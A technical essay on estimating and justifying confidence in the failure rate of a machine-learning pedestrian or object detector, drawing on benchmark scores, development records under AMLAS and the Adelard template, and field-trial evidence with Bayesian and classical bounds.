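# Confidence in a machine-learning sensor: combining benchmark, development and field-trial evidence

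## The sensor, its failures and what confidence means

A machine-learning sensor uses a trained model to turn raw signals into a report about the world. Examples are a camera system that marks pedestrians, a detector of runway signs on a taxiing aircraft, and a pose estimator that tells an industrial robot where a nearby person's arms are. Other parts of the machine act on these reports, so whoever approves the machine for use wants to know how often the reports will be wrong. Assessors estimate that rate from scores on public benchmark data, records of how the developers built the sensor, and trials in simulators and the real environment, because they cannot read it off the model's internal weights. This evidence comes in different units and from different conditions, so it is hard to combine into one statement, such as "95% confidence that the sensor misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand".

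The running example is a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. It closely resembles SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and once the time to collision falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian at that spot. If it finds one, the car brakes at full power.

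Such a detector can fail in two ways. A missed detection (a false negative) leaves a real pedestrian unreported. A false alarm (a false positive) reports a pedestrian where there is an animal, a traffic cone or nothing at all, and the car brakes needlessly, which is called ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can usually still control by braking. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A more sensitive detector is therefore not necessarily safer, because it misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms.

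A demand is one occasion on which the sensor must give a correct report, here one encounter with a pedestrian. The failure probability is the unknown chance that the sensor fails on a randomly chosen demand in use. Chance may seem out of place, since a trained model that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, locates the randomness in the inputs: the model is fixed, but what it will meet next is not. In symbols,

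failure probability = Σ OP(x) · fail(x),

where the sum runs over all possible demands x, fail(x) is 1 if the sensor fails on x and 0 if it does not, and OP(x) is the probability that x is the next demand. The function OP is the operational profile, which records how often each kind of demand occurs in actual use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same definition with an integral in place of the sum.

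The probability of failure depends as much on the profile as on the model. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 200 at night. If 5% of a driver's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, the probability of failure per encounter is about 1 in 2,900. If 30% happen at night, it is about 1 in 640 with the same software.

### Frames, objects and encounters

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb and stays in view for 12 camera frames, and the detector finds her in five of them. A per-frame count gives seven misses out of 12. A per-object count, as commonly used in object tracking, classes an object as "mostly tracked" if it is found for more than 80% of its time in view and "mostly lost" if it is found for less than 20%. The pedestrian, found for 42%, is in neither class. Whether the encounter was a failure depends on how the car uses the frames. It counts as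 one failed demand if the braking logic needs six detections out of 12, but not if five are enough.

Published requirements mix these units. SMIRK's detector may have a false negative rate of up to 7% within 50 metres, which might be good enough per frame but would be far too high per encounter. Its limit on false positives applies per image. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must also miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

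Pai works through the conversion for a detector of "No Entry" signs that warns pilots on the ground. The detector gets 12 images of a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses, which would leave the sign unconfirmed, is about 1 in 20,000. If the network has the same per-image miss rate but always misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the chance is 1 in 10. Pai grants that successive images of a runway are correlated and assumes independence only to set the requirement. Whoever later verifies the sensor must use realistic, correlated data.

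There is some evidence that real detectors are closer to the bad case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), looked at results on MOT16, a benchmark for tracking people in video. One of the strongest trackers missed about 24% of the appearances of people in individual frames. It also "mostly lost" 22% of the people, meaning that it lost them for more than 80% of their time in view. Hardly anyone would have been lost for that long if the misses had been random. Many of these people were probably distant or half hidden, and so hard to see in every frame. Whatever the cause, looking 12 times helps much less than the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

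Whether misses cause harm also depends on their pattern. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software stops tracking the vehicle only after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more lead to a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) generalises this into "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. Failing to detect an object far down the road may not be part of any such pattern.

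For these reasons, assessors have to define what counts as one demand before they start counting. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that allows or overrides a car's planned manoeuvre, and treats each invocation of the monitor as one demand, rather than each camera or radar sample that feeds it. For the pedestrian detector, the encounter is the natural choice, because in each encounter the car either brakes in time or does not. The failure of interest is then a missed pedestrian. False alarms don't belong to any encounter, so they need a separate denominator, such as hours driven, and a separate bound.

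### From a hazard to a number

The acceptable rate of misses depends on the whole vehicle. Its designers decide how often a given hazard may occur and divide that allowance among the parts. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top, component failures at the bottom and logic gates in between. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the event above it, and the probabilities roughly add when failures are rare. At an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

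In Pai's aircraft, a missing or false alert counts as a minor hazard, tolerable once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree allotted 4 failures in 10,000 flights to the sign detection. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because the average flight encounters two such signs. Under the 12-image calculation, this means the network may miss the sign in at most 10% of images.

Suppose, for the pedestrian detector, that society will tolerate one encounter in 100,000 in which neither the driver nor the emergency brake responds, and that drivers fail to brake in 1 encounter in 200. Under the AND gate, the emergency brake can then fail in 1 encounter in 500. An OR gate sits below it, since either a blind sensor or a fault in the radar, controller or brakes will defeat the system. Splitting the allowance equally between these two branches leaves the sensor with 1 in 1,000. This is the claimed bound,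 *p*, the failure probability that the sensor is claimed not to exceed.

The weak point in this derivation is the AND gate, which assumes that drivers and the sensor fail independently. Darkness and rain hamper both drivers and cameras. If drivers overlook 1 in 20 of the pedestrians the sensor misses, instead of 1 in 200, a sensor exactly at its bound would by itself produce five times the tolerated number of hazards. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) avoids the assumption by bounding how often the pose prediction fails, and then how often a dangerous contact occurs *given* that it has failed. Multiplying the two is valid whether or not the prediction failure and the contact share a cause.

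The number at the top of the tree is partly a political choice. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for learning systems. They list principles borrowed from elsewhere, including the British rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable and the French railway rule that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They think average human performance is the most promising yardstick for many learning systems.

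Developers usually aim for a stricter target than the bound they will have to defend. In the running example, their engineering goal, *ε*, is 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad make the same distinction between an engineering target and a claimed bound. The gap is useful because an assessor with good but incomplete grounds for thinking the developers reached 1 in 10,000 can use that belief to support the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000.

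### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" has at least three meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse because all three refer to numbers between 0 and 1.

Object detectors attach a confidence score to each box they draw around a possible object. In YOLO, the family of detectors that includes SMIRK's network, training pushes this score towards the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the box and the object's true outline. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a score of 50% may therefore mean that the box certainly contains an object but is badly placed, or that it is perfectly placed but has an even chance of being empty. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold, and lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Each score applies to a single detection, and a wrong detection can still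 score high.

The confidence level of a classical statistical test is a property of the test procedure. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), 20 independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the failure probability. If the true value were 14%, the chance of 20 trials without a failure would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Higher values would make that result even less likely, so the test excludes them. Over many repetitions, bounds computed this way would cover the true value at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 14%, because the calculation uses no information about the system apart from the 20 trials. Combining bounds also lowers the overall confidence level. The method in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* requires both of its bounds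 to hold at once, so an overall level of 95% would require about 97.5% for each.

The third meaning is an assessor's probability that a bound holds. It can draw on anything the assessor knows, and it changes as evidence arrives. Prior confidence, *θ*, is the probability before the trials that the engineering goal has been met. Posterior confidence is the probability after the trials that the claimed bound holds. Bayes' rule connects the two by adjusting the weight of each possible failure probability according to how likely it made the trial results, then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

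Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities, each with probability one half: the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, or it misses 1 in 100. A trial of 200 encounters then produces no misses. The probability of this result is 98% at the lower miss rate and 13% at the higher one. Only the lower rate meets the bound of 1 in 1,000, so the posterior confidence that the detector meets the bound is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.13), or about 88%. If the trial had produced one miss, the posterior confidence would have been about 7%.

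This calculation depends on how bad the assessor assumes the bad detector to be. If it misses 1 in 900, only just breaking the bound, it also had an 80% chance of passing the trial cleanly, and the posterior confidence is only 55%. The trial and the prior confidence of one half are the same as before, but the assessor has placed the other half of the belief on a different miss rate. The evidence seldom determines which rate to use, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with what the assessor has justified.

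The share of objects that a sensor finds in a test set can be mistaken for confidence in this third sense. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a detector of traffic cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method converts these counts into a degree of belief of 0.956 in a claim about the detector's performance, with a tiny amount assigned to uncertainty, and then adds more uncertainty for doubts about the data. But 0.956 is essentially the share of cones found. From the same counts, an assessor who initially considered all miss rates equally likely would be over 99% sure that the rate is below 6%, and practically certain that it is above 1 in 1,000. A full claim needs to state both how often the sensor fails and how sure the assessor is of that rate. For instance, an example claim in the Adelard report is that a system finds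 95% of the traffic lights in the Brazilian city of Vitória, with 60% confidence.

### The Adelard template

The Adelard report provides templates for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link evidence to a claim about a system. In its sensor template, two branches support the top-level claim that the learned component meets its object-recognition requirements.

One branch, on development, covers whether the type of algorithm suits the task, whether the software tools are trustworthy, whether the data are sufficient, varied and relevant, and whether competent people followed a sound training process. The other covers simulated and real trials of the sensor in its application. Each branch has a place for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that development may provide a prior belief about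 the sensor, which the trials then update.

A separate claim, called a side claim, must justify the step from the two branches to the conclusion. The report calls the side claim "extremely important and technically challenging" and mentions conservative Bayesian inference as one approach. The template marks where the justification goes, but the user must supply it.

In their report, Bloomfield and colleagues sort the evidence on reliability into four layers. The generic layer holds results on public data sets. These can show that the underlying software is well made and fast enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues think they are unlikely to support a claim about the quality of a sensor's predictions in a particular application, since the images are unlikely to be representative of it. The development layer holds tests on data for the task itself, such as one in which a traffic-light detector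 found 87% of the lights in its test set. In the simulation layer, engineers can stage a child running into the road as often as they like without risk, though computer-generated images may not affect the network as real ones do. The real environment supplies authentic inputs, including ones nobody anticipated, but engineers have little control over the conditions and tests are hard to repeat.

Each layer has its own measures, from averaged benchmark scores to accidents per million miles, and the argument has to derive one failure probability from them all. Salay and colleagues objected that the template omits a necessary step in that derivation. Its sample claims include a crash rate for a whole vehicle and the 87% figure for traffic lights, but it doesn't show how the second affects the first. The Adelard report lists a related gap among its defeaters for the sensor, the lack of validated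 models for inferring the sensor's reliability. The remedies it offers are more sophisticated models and further research.

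## What a benchmark score says about reliability in use

The 87% in the Adelard report's traffic-light example is a recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds. It comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of images on which people have marked the right answers, with rules for scoring a detector against them. The remaining 13% is the share of appearances that the detector missed in single images at one software setting. An assessor needs several further facts to turn it into a probability of failure per encounter.

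### How benchmarks score a detector

Annotators draw a box around every object of interest, and the detector draws boxes of its own. The scoring program compares two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A detection counts as correct if this ratio reaches the overlap threshold, often 0.5. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that, at a threshold of 0.5, a box centred on the object can be 41% too wide and too tall and still pass, while a box of the right size fails if it is shifted by more than about 18% both horizontally and vertically.

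A correct detection is a true positive (TP). Unmatched objects are the false negatives (FN), and unmatched boxes the false positives (FP). From these counts,

recall = TP / (TP + FN) and precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Precision is the share of detections that are right. Both numbers depend on the decision threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence. For each level of recall *r*, the scoring program finds the best precision *p(r)* that the detector can reach at any threshold with at least that recall, and then averages over all levels:

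AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the kinds of object. On COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, it also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

AP is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not require choosing a decision threshold, but a detector in a car runs at one threshold. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) reports an AP of 85.6% for a detector tested on German street scenes. The detector missed 13.5% of the lights at a threshold of 0.5 and 9% at a threshold of 0.2. The AP was the same in both cases because it covers the whole range of thresholds. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider precision and recall at the threshold in use more relevant to an assurance case.

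### From counts to failed encounters

The table below gives invented counts for one pedestrian detector. Each row covers 1,000 images.

| Test | Pedestrians | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy streets, threshold 0.5 | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 150 | 87% | 85% |
| Busy streets, threshold 0.2 | 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 400 | 93% | 70% |
| Quiet roads, threshold 0.5 | 100 | 87 | 13 | 150 | 87% | 37% |

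At the same threshold, the detector finds 87% of pedestrians and raises 150 false alarms per 1,000 images on both quiet roads and busy streets. Its precision still drops from 85% on busy streets to 37% on quiet roads, because pedestrians are a tenth as common there. Precision measured on images full of people therefore doesn't apply to ordinary driving. The number of false alarms per image is easier to carry over, and can be converted to an hourly rate using the frame rate. At ten images a second, 150 false alarms per 1,000 images would be 5,400 an hour. How many of them cause ghost braking depends on the rest of the car, such as SMIRK's radar check.

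Recall doesn't depend on how common pedestrians are but, like any per-image count, it doesn't determine how many encounters fail. Suppose the 1,000 pedestrians on the busy streets are 100 people who each appear in ten images, and the car brakes if the detector finds a person in at least five of the ten. If the 130 misses at the higher threshold are spread evenly, each person is missed once or twice and the car brakes every time. With the same recall of 87%, up to 21 of the 100 encounters can fail if the misses are concentrated on fewer people, because six misses of the same person are enough to keep the car from braking.

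The traffic-light study gives a real example of this difference. On images from the Brazilian city of Vitória, the detector found only 57% of the lights at the higher threshold and 62% at the lower one. Possatti and colleagues also drove the car towards lights in the same city, using a map of the relevant lights' positions, and recorded when the whole system first read each light correctly. On five approaches, it did so 59 to 100 metres away at the higher threshold and 84 to 100 metres away at the lower one. No failures in five approaches is weak evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still about 45%. One correct reading is also a low standard for success, as the readings at the higher threshold were unstable.

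Distance matters in this example because a light missed at 90 metres and found at 80 does no harm. For pedestrians, occlusion (part of the person being blocked from view) matters as well. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight detectors and found that occlusion consistently raised miss rates. Overall recall therefore depends on how many partly hidden people the test set contains. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that current ways of dividing up the test data prevent an evaluation suited to the application. They use the outlines of objects in street scenes to sort errors into categories, then compute a miss rate filtered by category.

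Benchmarks also define "pedestrian" differently. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, CityPersons separates pedestrians from riders, people sitting down and people in unusual postures, while LLVIP, a set of images taken in the dark, puts everyone into one class. The emergency brake has to work for all of them, so a recall for "pedestrians" may leave out people the car could hit.

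### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose the detector finds 870 of 1,000 pedestrians, and each pedestrian is an independent draw from the same source of images. The standard error of the recall is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 84.9% to 89.1%. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate when the proportion is near 0 or 1, gives 84.8% to 88.9%. If the 1,000 include the same people in successive frames, the true uncertainty is larger.

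This interval covers sampling error, the variation that comes from which images happened to be in the test. A larger test narrows it, and with 100,000 pedestrians it would extend only 0.2 points either way. But the interval describes recall on further images from the same source. It doesn't account for a different camera, city or season, and neither would a larger test from that source.

The traffic-light results show how large the omitted part can be. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the detector's AP was 0.85 on the German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on the Brazilian one. At the higher decision threshold, its recall on 23,550 German lights was 86.5%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points. Recall fell to 54.8% on the American lights and 57.2% on the Brazilian ones, and both drops are more than sixty times that 0.4-point margin.

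Resemblance between particular recordings may have mattered more to the detector's scores than the country where they were made. Possatti and colleagues trained the detector on German and American images and no Brazilian ones (the Adelard report wrongly lists all three), yet it did worst on the American test. Another study in the Adelard review reached an AP of 0.885 on American lights from the same collection, and its models clearly benefited from extra training images very similar to the test images.

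These scores are from 2019 and are weak evidence of what detectors can do now, but scores still depend on where the images come from. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same standard detector separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. The detectors trained on two datasets of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K, scored an mAP of 0.40 and 0.30 on their own test images. When the researchers swapped the test sets, one detector scored 0.275 and the other 0.025, although the scoring covered only kinds of object that both datasets label. Accepting labels with a similar meaning raised these scores by less than 0.02, so different names for the same object explain little of the loss. Nobody could have predicted from the scores of 0.40 and 0.30 that one detector would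 perform tolerably on the other dataset's images while the other failed almost completely.

A bigger training set doesn't guarantee that a detector will work well on other data either. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset of driving images, reports that detectors trained on LLVIP did poorly on other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

### Rankings carry over better than levels

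The best-known test of whether benchmark scores carry over to new data used ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing programs that name the object in a picture. Recht and colleagues built a replacement test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection method. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the drop in accuracy at 11–14% and reviews the explanations. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. Others suspected a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, or a scoring rule that ignores how sure the model is. Another possibility is that many pictures have several right answers but the scoring accepts only one.

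Faulty labels may account for some of the drop. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. To estimate the errors in ImageNetV2, they took images on which two very different models gave the same answer. The shared answer differed from the corrected label on 4.7% of these images in ImageNet, and from the dataset's own label on 11.2% in ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to bad labels, at least 436 among 10,000 images. This assumes that the models are equally accurate on both sets, whereas Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to harder images in ImageNetV2. If the new images are harder, the two models will also agree on more wrong answers.

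For an assessor, the size of the drop matters more than its cause. Scores fell by more than ten points on data collected in a careful attempt to sample the same source again, and that drop is far larger than the claimed miss rate of one in a thousand.

Models' rankings are more stable than their scores. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reported a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on data from changed conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can validly mean, finds that rankings on ImageNet also stay largely the same when accuracy is measured differently. In language models, the correlation between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data is so well known that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes it statistically before comparing results across unfamiliar test sets.

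Such a correlation helps developers choose a model. To predict the sensor's accuracy from it, an assessor would need to fit a line to results from several models tested on labelled images from the new conditions. An assessor who has those images can test the sensor on them directly.

Some methods estimate accuracy under new conditions without labels, using the model's own outputs, such as its confidence in each answer. *ALSA* (2025) proposes one that kept its average error below 10% on every dataset, while the older methods in the comparison exceeded 10% on at least one. It also acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the mix of subgroups changes and the model has learned a misleading association. They might therefore fail for a pedestrian detector that has learned to expect people near zebra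 crossings and is used on a country road. Even where the methods work, their errors of several percentage points are too large to establish a bound of 0.1%, though the estimates can still warn of a drop in accuracy.

### A retinal-screening model in the clinic

Google's model for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is one of the few machine-learning sensors with published results from both benchmark images and years of use. It grades photographs of the back of the eye. Clinics refer a patient to a specialist if the model reports moderate or worse disease, reports swelling in the central retina, or cannot grade the picture.

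*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's recall, which medical papers call "sensitivity", over time. In 2016, at the more sensitive of two thresholds, the model found 97.5% of the cases needing referral in American benchmark images and 96.1% in French ones. In a 2019 study of patients at Indian clinics, it found between 88.9% and 93.0% of cases of moderate or worse disease. In a Thai screening programme, reported in 2022, it found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. After the model had screened some 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, Brant and colleagues checked a random sample and estimated that it had found 95.9% of sight-threatening cases.

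The definitions of disease differ between these studies, and the developers had trained the model partly on images from Indian hospitals, so the figures don't isolate the effect of using the model outside the laboratory. Still, the sensitivities differ by less than ten percentage points, far less than the traffic-light results do.

The larger gap lies in photographs that receive no grade. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that social and environmental conditions affected the model's performance. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* more broadly criticizes many studies of retinal screening for using high-quality images and overlooking missing or poor ones. In the Indian sample, the model could not grade 20.9% of the photographs,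 while human graders rejected 13.1%. The model rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones, so the share it rejects depends on the ages of a clinic's patients.

Whether the model is reliable therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If every ungraded photograph is a failed demand, the model fails on one patient in five. If a failure is a severe case graded as something milder, the rate among gradable photographs is 3%. If a failure is a severe case that the clinic doesn't refer, there were none, because the model graded all four understated cases as moderate, which still leads to a referral. With no such failures in 146 severe cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 2%. The sample also included only photographs on which three specialists had reached agreement, which may have removed difficult ones.

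The same study shows how rarity lowers precision. Only 3.7% of the patients had severe disease, and about half of the model's "severe" grades were right. In a test set where 20% of patients had severe disease, precision would be 87% with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among the other patients.

### Reused tests and faulty labels

A benchmark score can be misleading even for images from the same source, because developers test many versions of a model on the same images and keep the best. Suppose 50 versions all have a true recall of 87%, and developers test each on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If the versions' misses were independent, the best would score about 89.4% by luck alone. Its 95% interval would run from 87.3% to 91.2% and exclude the true value. Real versions tend to miss the same people, which reduces the effect, but the interval is valid only if developers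 did not choose the version by its score on that test.

The risk that a benchmark score overstates reliability is greatest for rare conditions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on misleading cues. The researchers chose settings by their validation scores, which significantly overestimated performance on the final test. In most of the datasets, the validation data had only two examples from each minority group, so a long search could find a model that got both right by chance. The same could happen with a pedestrian test that includes only two wheelchair users.

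A model can also score well by memorising training images that are near-duplicates of test images. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined this for programs that recognise malicious software from a picture of its code. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy, though not significantly on every dataset, and further tests traced the drop to copied test images rather than to the smaller training set. Neighbouring video frames are also near-duplicates, so developers of a pedestrian detector need to assign whole recordings, or preferably whole streets, to either training or testing.

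A benchmark's labels can be wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The main fault was missing boxes. The original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers deliberately marked "don't care", and many of the omitted objects were small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, missing boxes amounted to only 2.4% of KITTI's original labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found a higher error rate for pedestrians, with at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations missing or inaccurate.

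Recall leaves out unlabelled pedestrians, and a detection of one counts as a false alarm. If the labels omit 11.1% of pedestrians, the lowest rate among the four datasets, then for every 1,000 labelled pedestrians there are about 125 unlabelled ones. A detector that finds 870 of the labelled pedestrians has a recall over everyone of between 77% and 88%, depending on how many of the 125 it finds. That range is more than twice as wide as the confidence interval. Labels can also mark people who aren't there. If one label in a hundred does so, a perfect detector appears to miss 1% of pedestrians, ten times the claimed bound in the running example.

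Corrected labels can also overturn a ranking. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings in their tests as largely stable, but KITTI is an exception. On its original labels, the best of six detectors had an mAP of 78.5% and had been trained on KITTI. Grounding DINO, which searches for objects described in words, came fourth with 29.2%. On the corrected labels, the former leader fell to 27.3% and Grounding DINO came first with 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original data. If so, part of their high score measured agreement with the annotators' habits.

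### The claims each benchmark can support

The Adelard report gives the example of a detector that processes at least 20 images a second on COCO, a generic benchmark, with an mAP of at least 0.5. This result shows that the software works and is fast enough, and it gives some reason to think that developers could retrain the detector if the car had to operate somewhere new. It can also help them choose between designs, as long as they keep KITTI in mind, but it can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians the detector would miss.

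An application-specific benchmark can support, for example, the claim that with 95% confidence the detector finds between 84.8% and 88.9% of labelled pedestrians in single images from this camera on these roads, when the decision and overlap thresholds are both 0.5. The claim has to keep the unit that was counted, which here is labelled pedestrians. The Adelard report turns a recall of 0.87 into the claim that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of *images* containing them, which doesn't follow when images contain several lights.

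Bloomfield and colleagues require a further claim to extend such a claim to actual use, namely that the test data represent the operating environment. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, add that the test must be able to expose the relevant faults, that the measured quantity must correlate with the performance the system needs, and that the result must hold even for causes of failure nobody has identified. They show why the ability to expose faults needs its own argument. In a network trained on CityPersons, they identified internal features that responded to the lower half of the body. These features were active in over 80% of cases when the legs were visible, and in 25% or fewer when the researchers masked the legs. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this reliance on legs, and the reliance would barely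 have affected recall if parked cars hid the legs of only a few people in the test.

Refuting a reliability claim takes less evidence than supporting one. Suppose tests on representative night-time encounters show that the detector misses at least 2% of pedestrians, and at least a tenth of all encounters happen at night. The overall failure probability is then at least 1 in 500, twice the claimed bound of 1 in 1,000, however well the detector performs by day.

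## Turning development records into a prior probability

While a benchmark score measures a finished model's performance on one set of images, the development record describes how the developers built it. The record covers the data they collected and labelled, the split between training and test data, the training runs, robustness tests, checks of the software tools, the competence of the staff, and any changes made during development. An assessor uses this record to judge the prior confidence *θ* that the sensor meets its engineering goal *ε*, which for the pedestrian detector is 1 miss in 10,000.

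### What each stage of development can rule out

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, sorts this evidence into six stages. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out its first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Borg and colleagues followed that version for SMIRK. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

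| Stage | Evidence in the record | What the evidence can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the sensor, descriptions of the car and its surroundings | A sensor built for the wrong task or the wrong roads |
| 2. Requirements | Numerical targets for the model, checked by experts or in simulation | Targets that a model could meet while the car remained unsafe |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, a log of collection and labelling, separate data sets | Specific gaps, such as too few images of heavy rain |
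| 4. Learning | A log of design choices, results of internal tests | A model that fails the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | Tests on data that the developers never saw, formal proofs | A good score that came only from fitting the developers' data |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the car's own computer, a monitoring plan | Errors introduced by moving the model to that computer |

The stop-sign detector shows why the requirements stage is difficult. It must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues combine these requirements into one, an mAP of at least 0.90. The developers then have to show that a detector meeting this target also meets all three requirements, although average precision doesn't determine the miss rate at the decision threshold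 in use.

Hawkins and colleagues give an example closer to the pedestrian detector. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The corresponding rule for the model is that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the developers also need to limit misses.

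AMLAS has four criteria for data:

- Relevance means that the images resemble what the sensor will meet in use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't have.
- Accuracy mainly concerns the labels. The developers train the labelling staff and check random samples of their work.
- Balance means having enough examples of each class. The developers merge some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.
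- Completeness means that the images cover the conditions of use. The example lists six conditions, including rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur. The images include too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

Meeting these criteria doesn't establish a failure rate. A balanced data set contains rare signs far more often than a driver meets them, and the verification data deliberately include many difficult scenes, such as half-hidden signs in fog. Neither set matches the operational profile, so the share of failures in either is not the probability of failure in use.

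The Adelard template also covers tools and staff. Developers can support its claim about tools by applying static analysis, which examines code without running it, to their machine-learning libraries. Bloomfield and colleagues list several defeaters for the data, including deliberate poisoning and irrelevant features that dominate what the model learns.

A serious fault in the development record can lower *θ* a great deal, but the absence of that fault raises it only a little. For example, the verification score is almost no evidence of the detector's performance if the developers trained it on the verification images. Keeping those images separate removes one reason for doubt, but the detector may still miss 1 pedestrian in 500.

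### Starting from a track record

The assessor first specifies the version of the detector, what counts as a demand, and the conditions of use. The goal *ε* comes from the sensor's requirements, so the assessor only has to judge *θ*.

A natural starting point for *θ* is the success rate of similar projects. Suppose 17 of 20 comparable detectors later proved to meet their goals, a success rate of 85%. An assessor who initially considered all success rates equally likely would set *θ* at (17 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 0.82.

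Twenty detectors are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 62% to 97%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 66%, so a cautious assessor would repeat the analysis with *θ* = 0.66.

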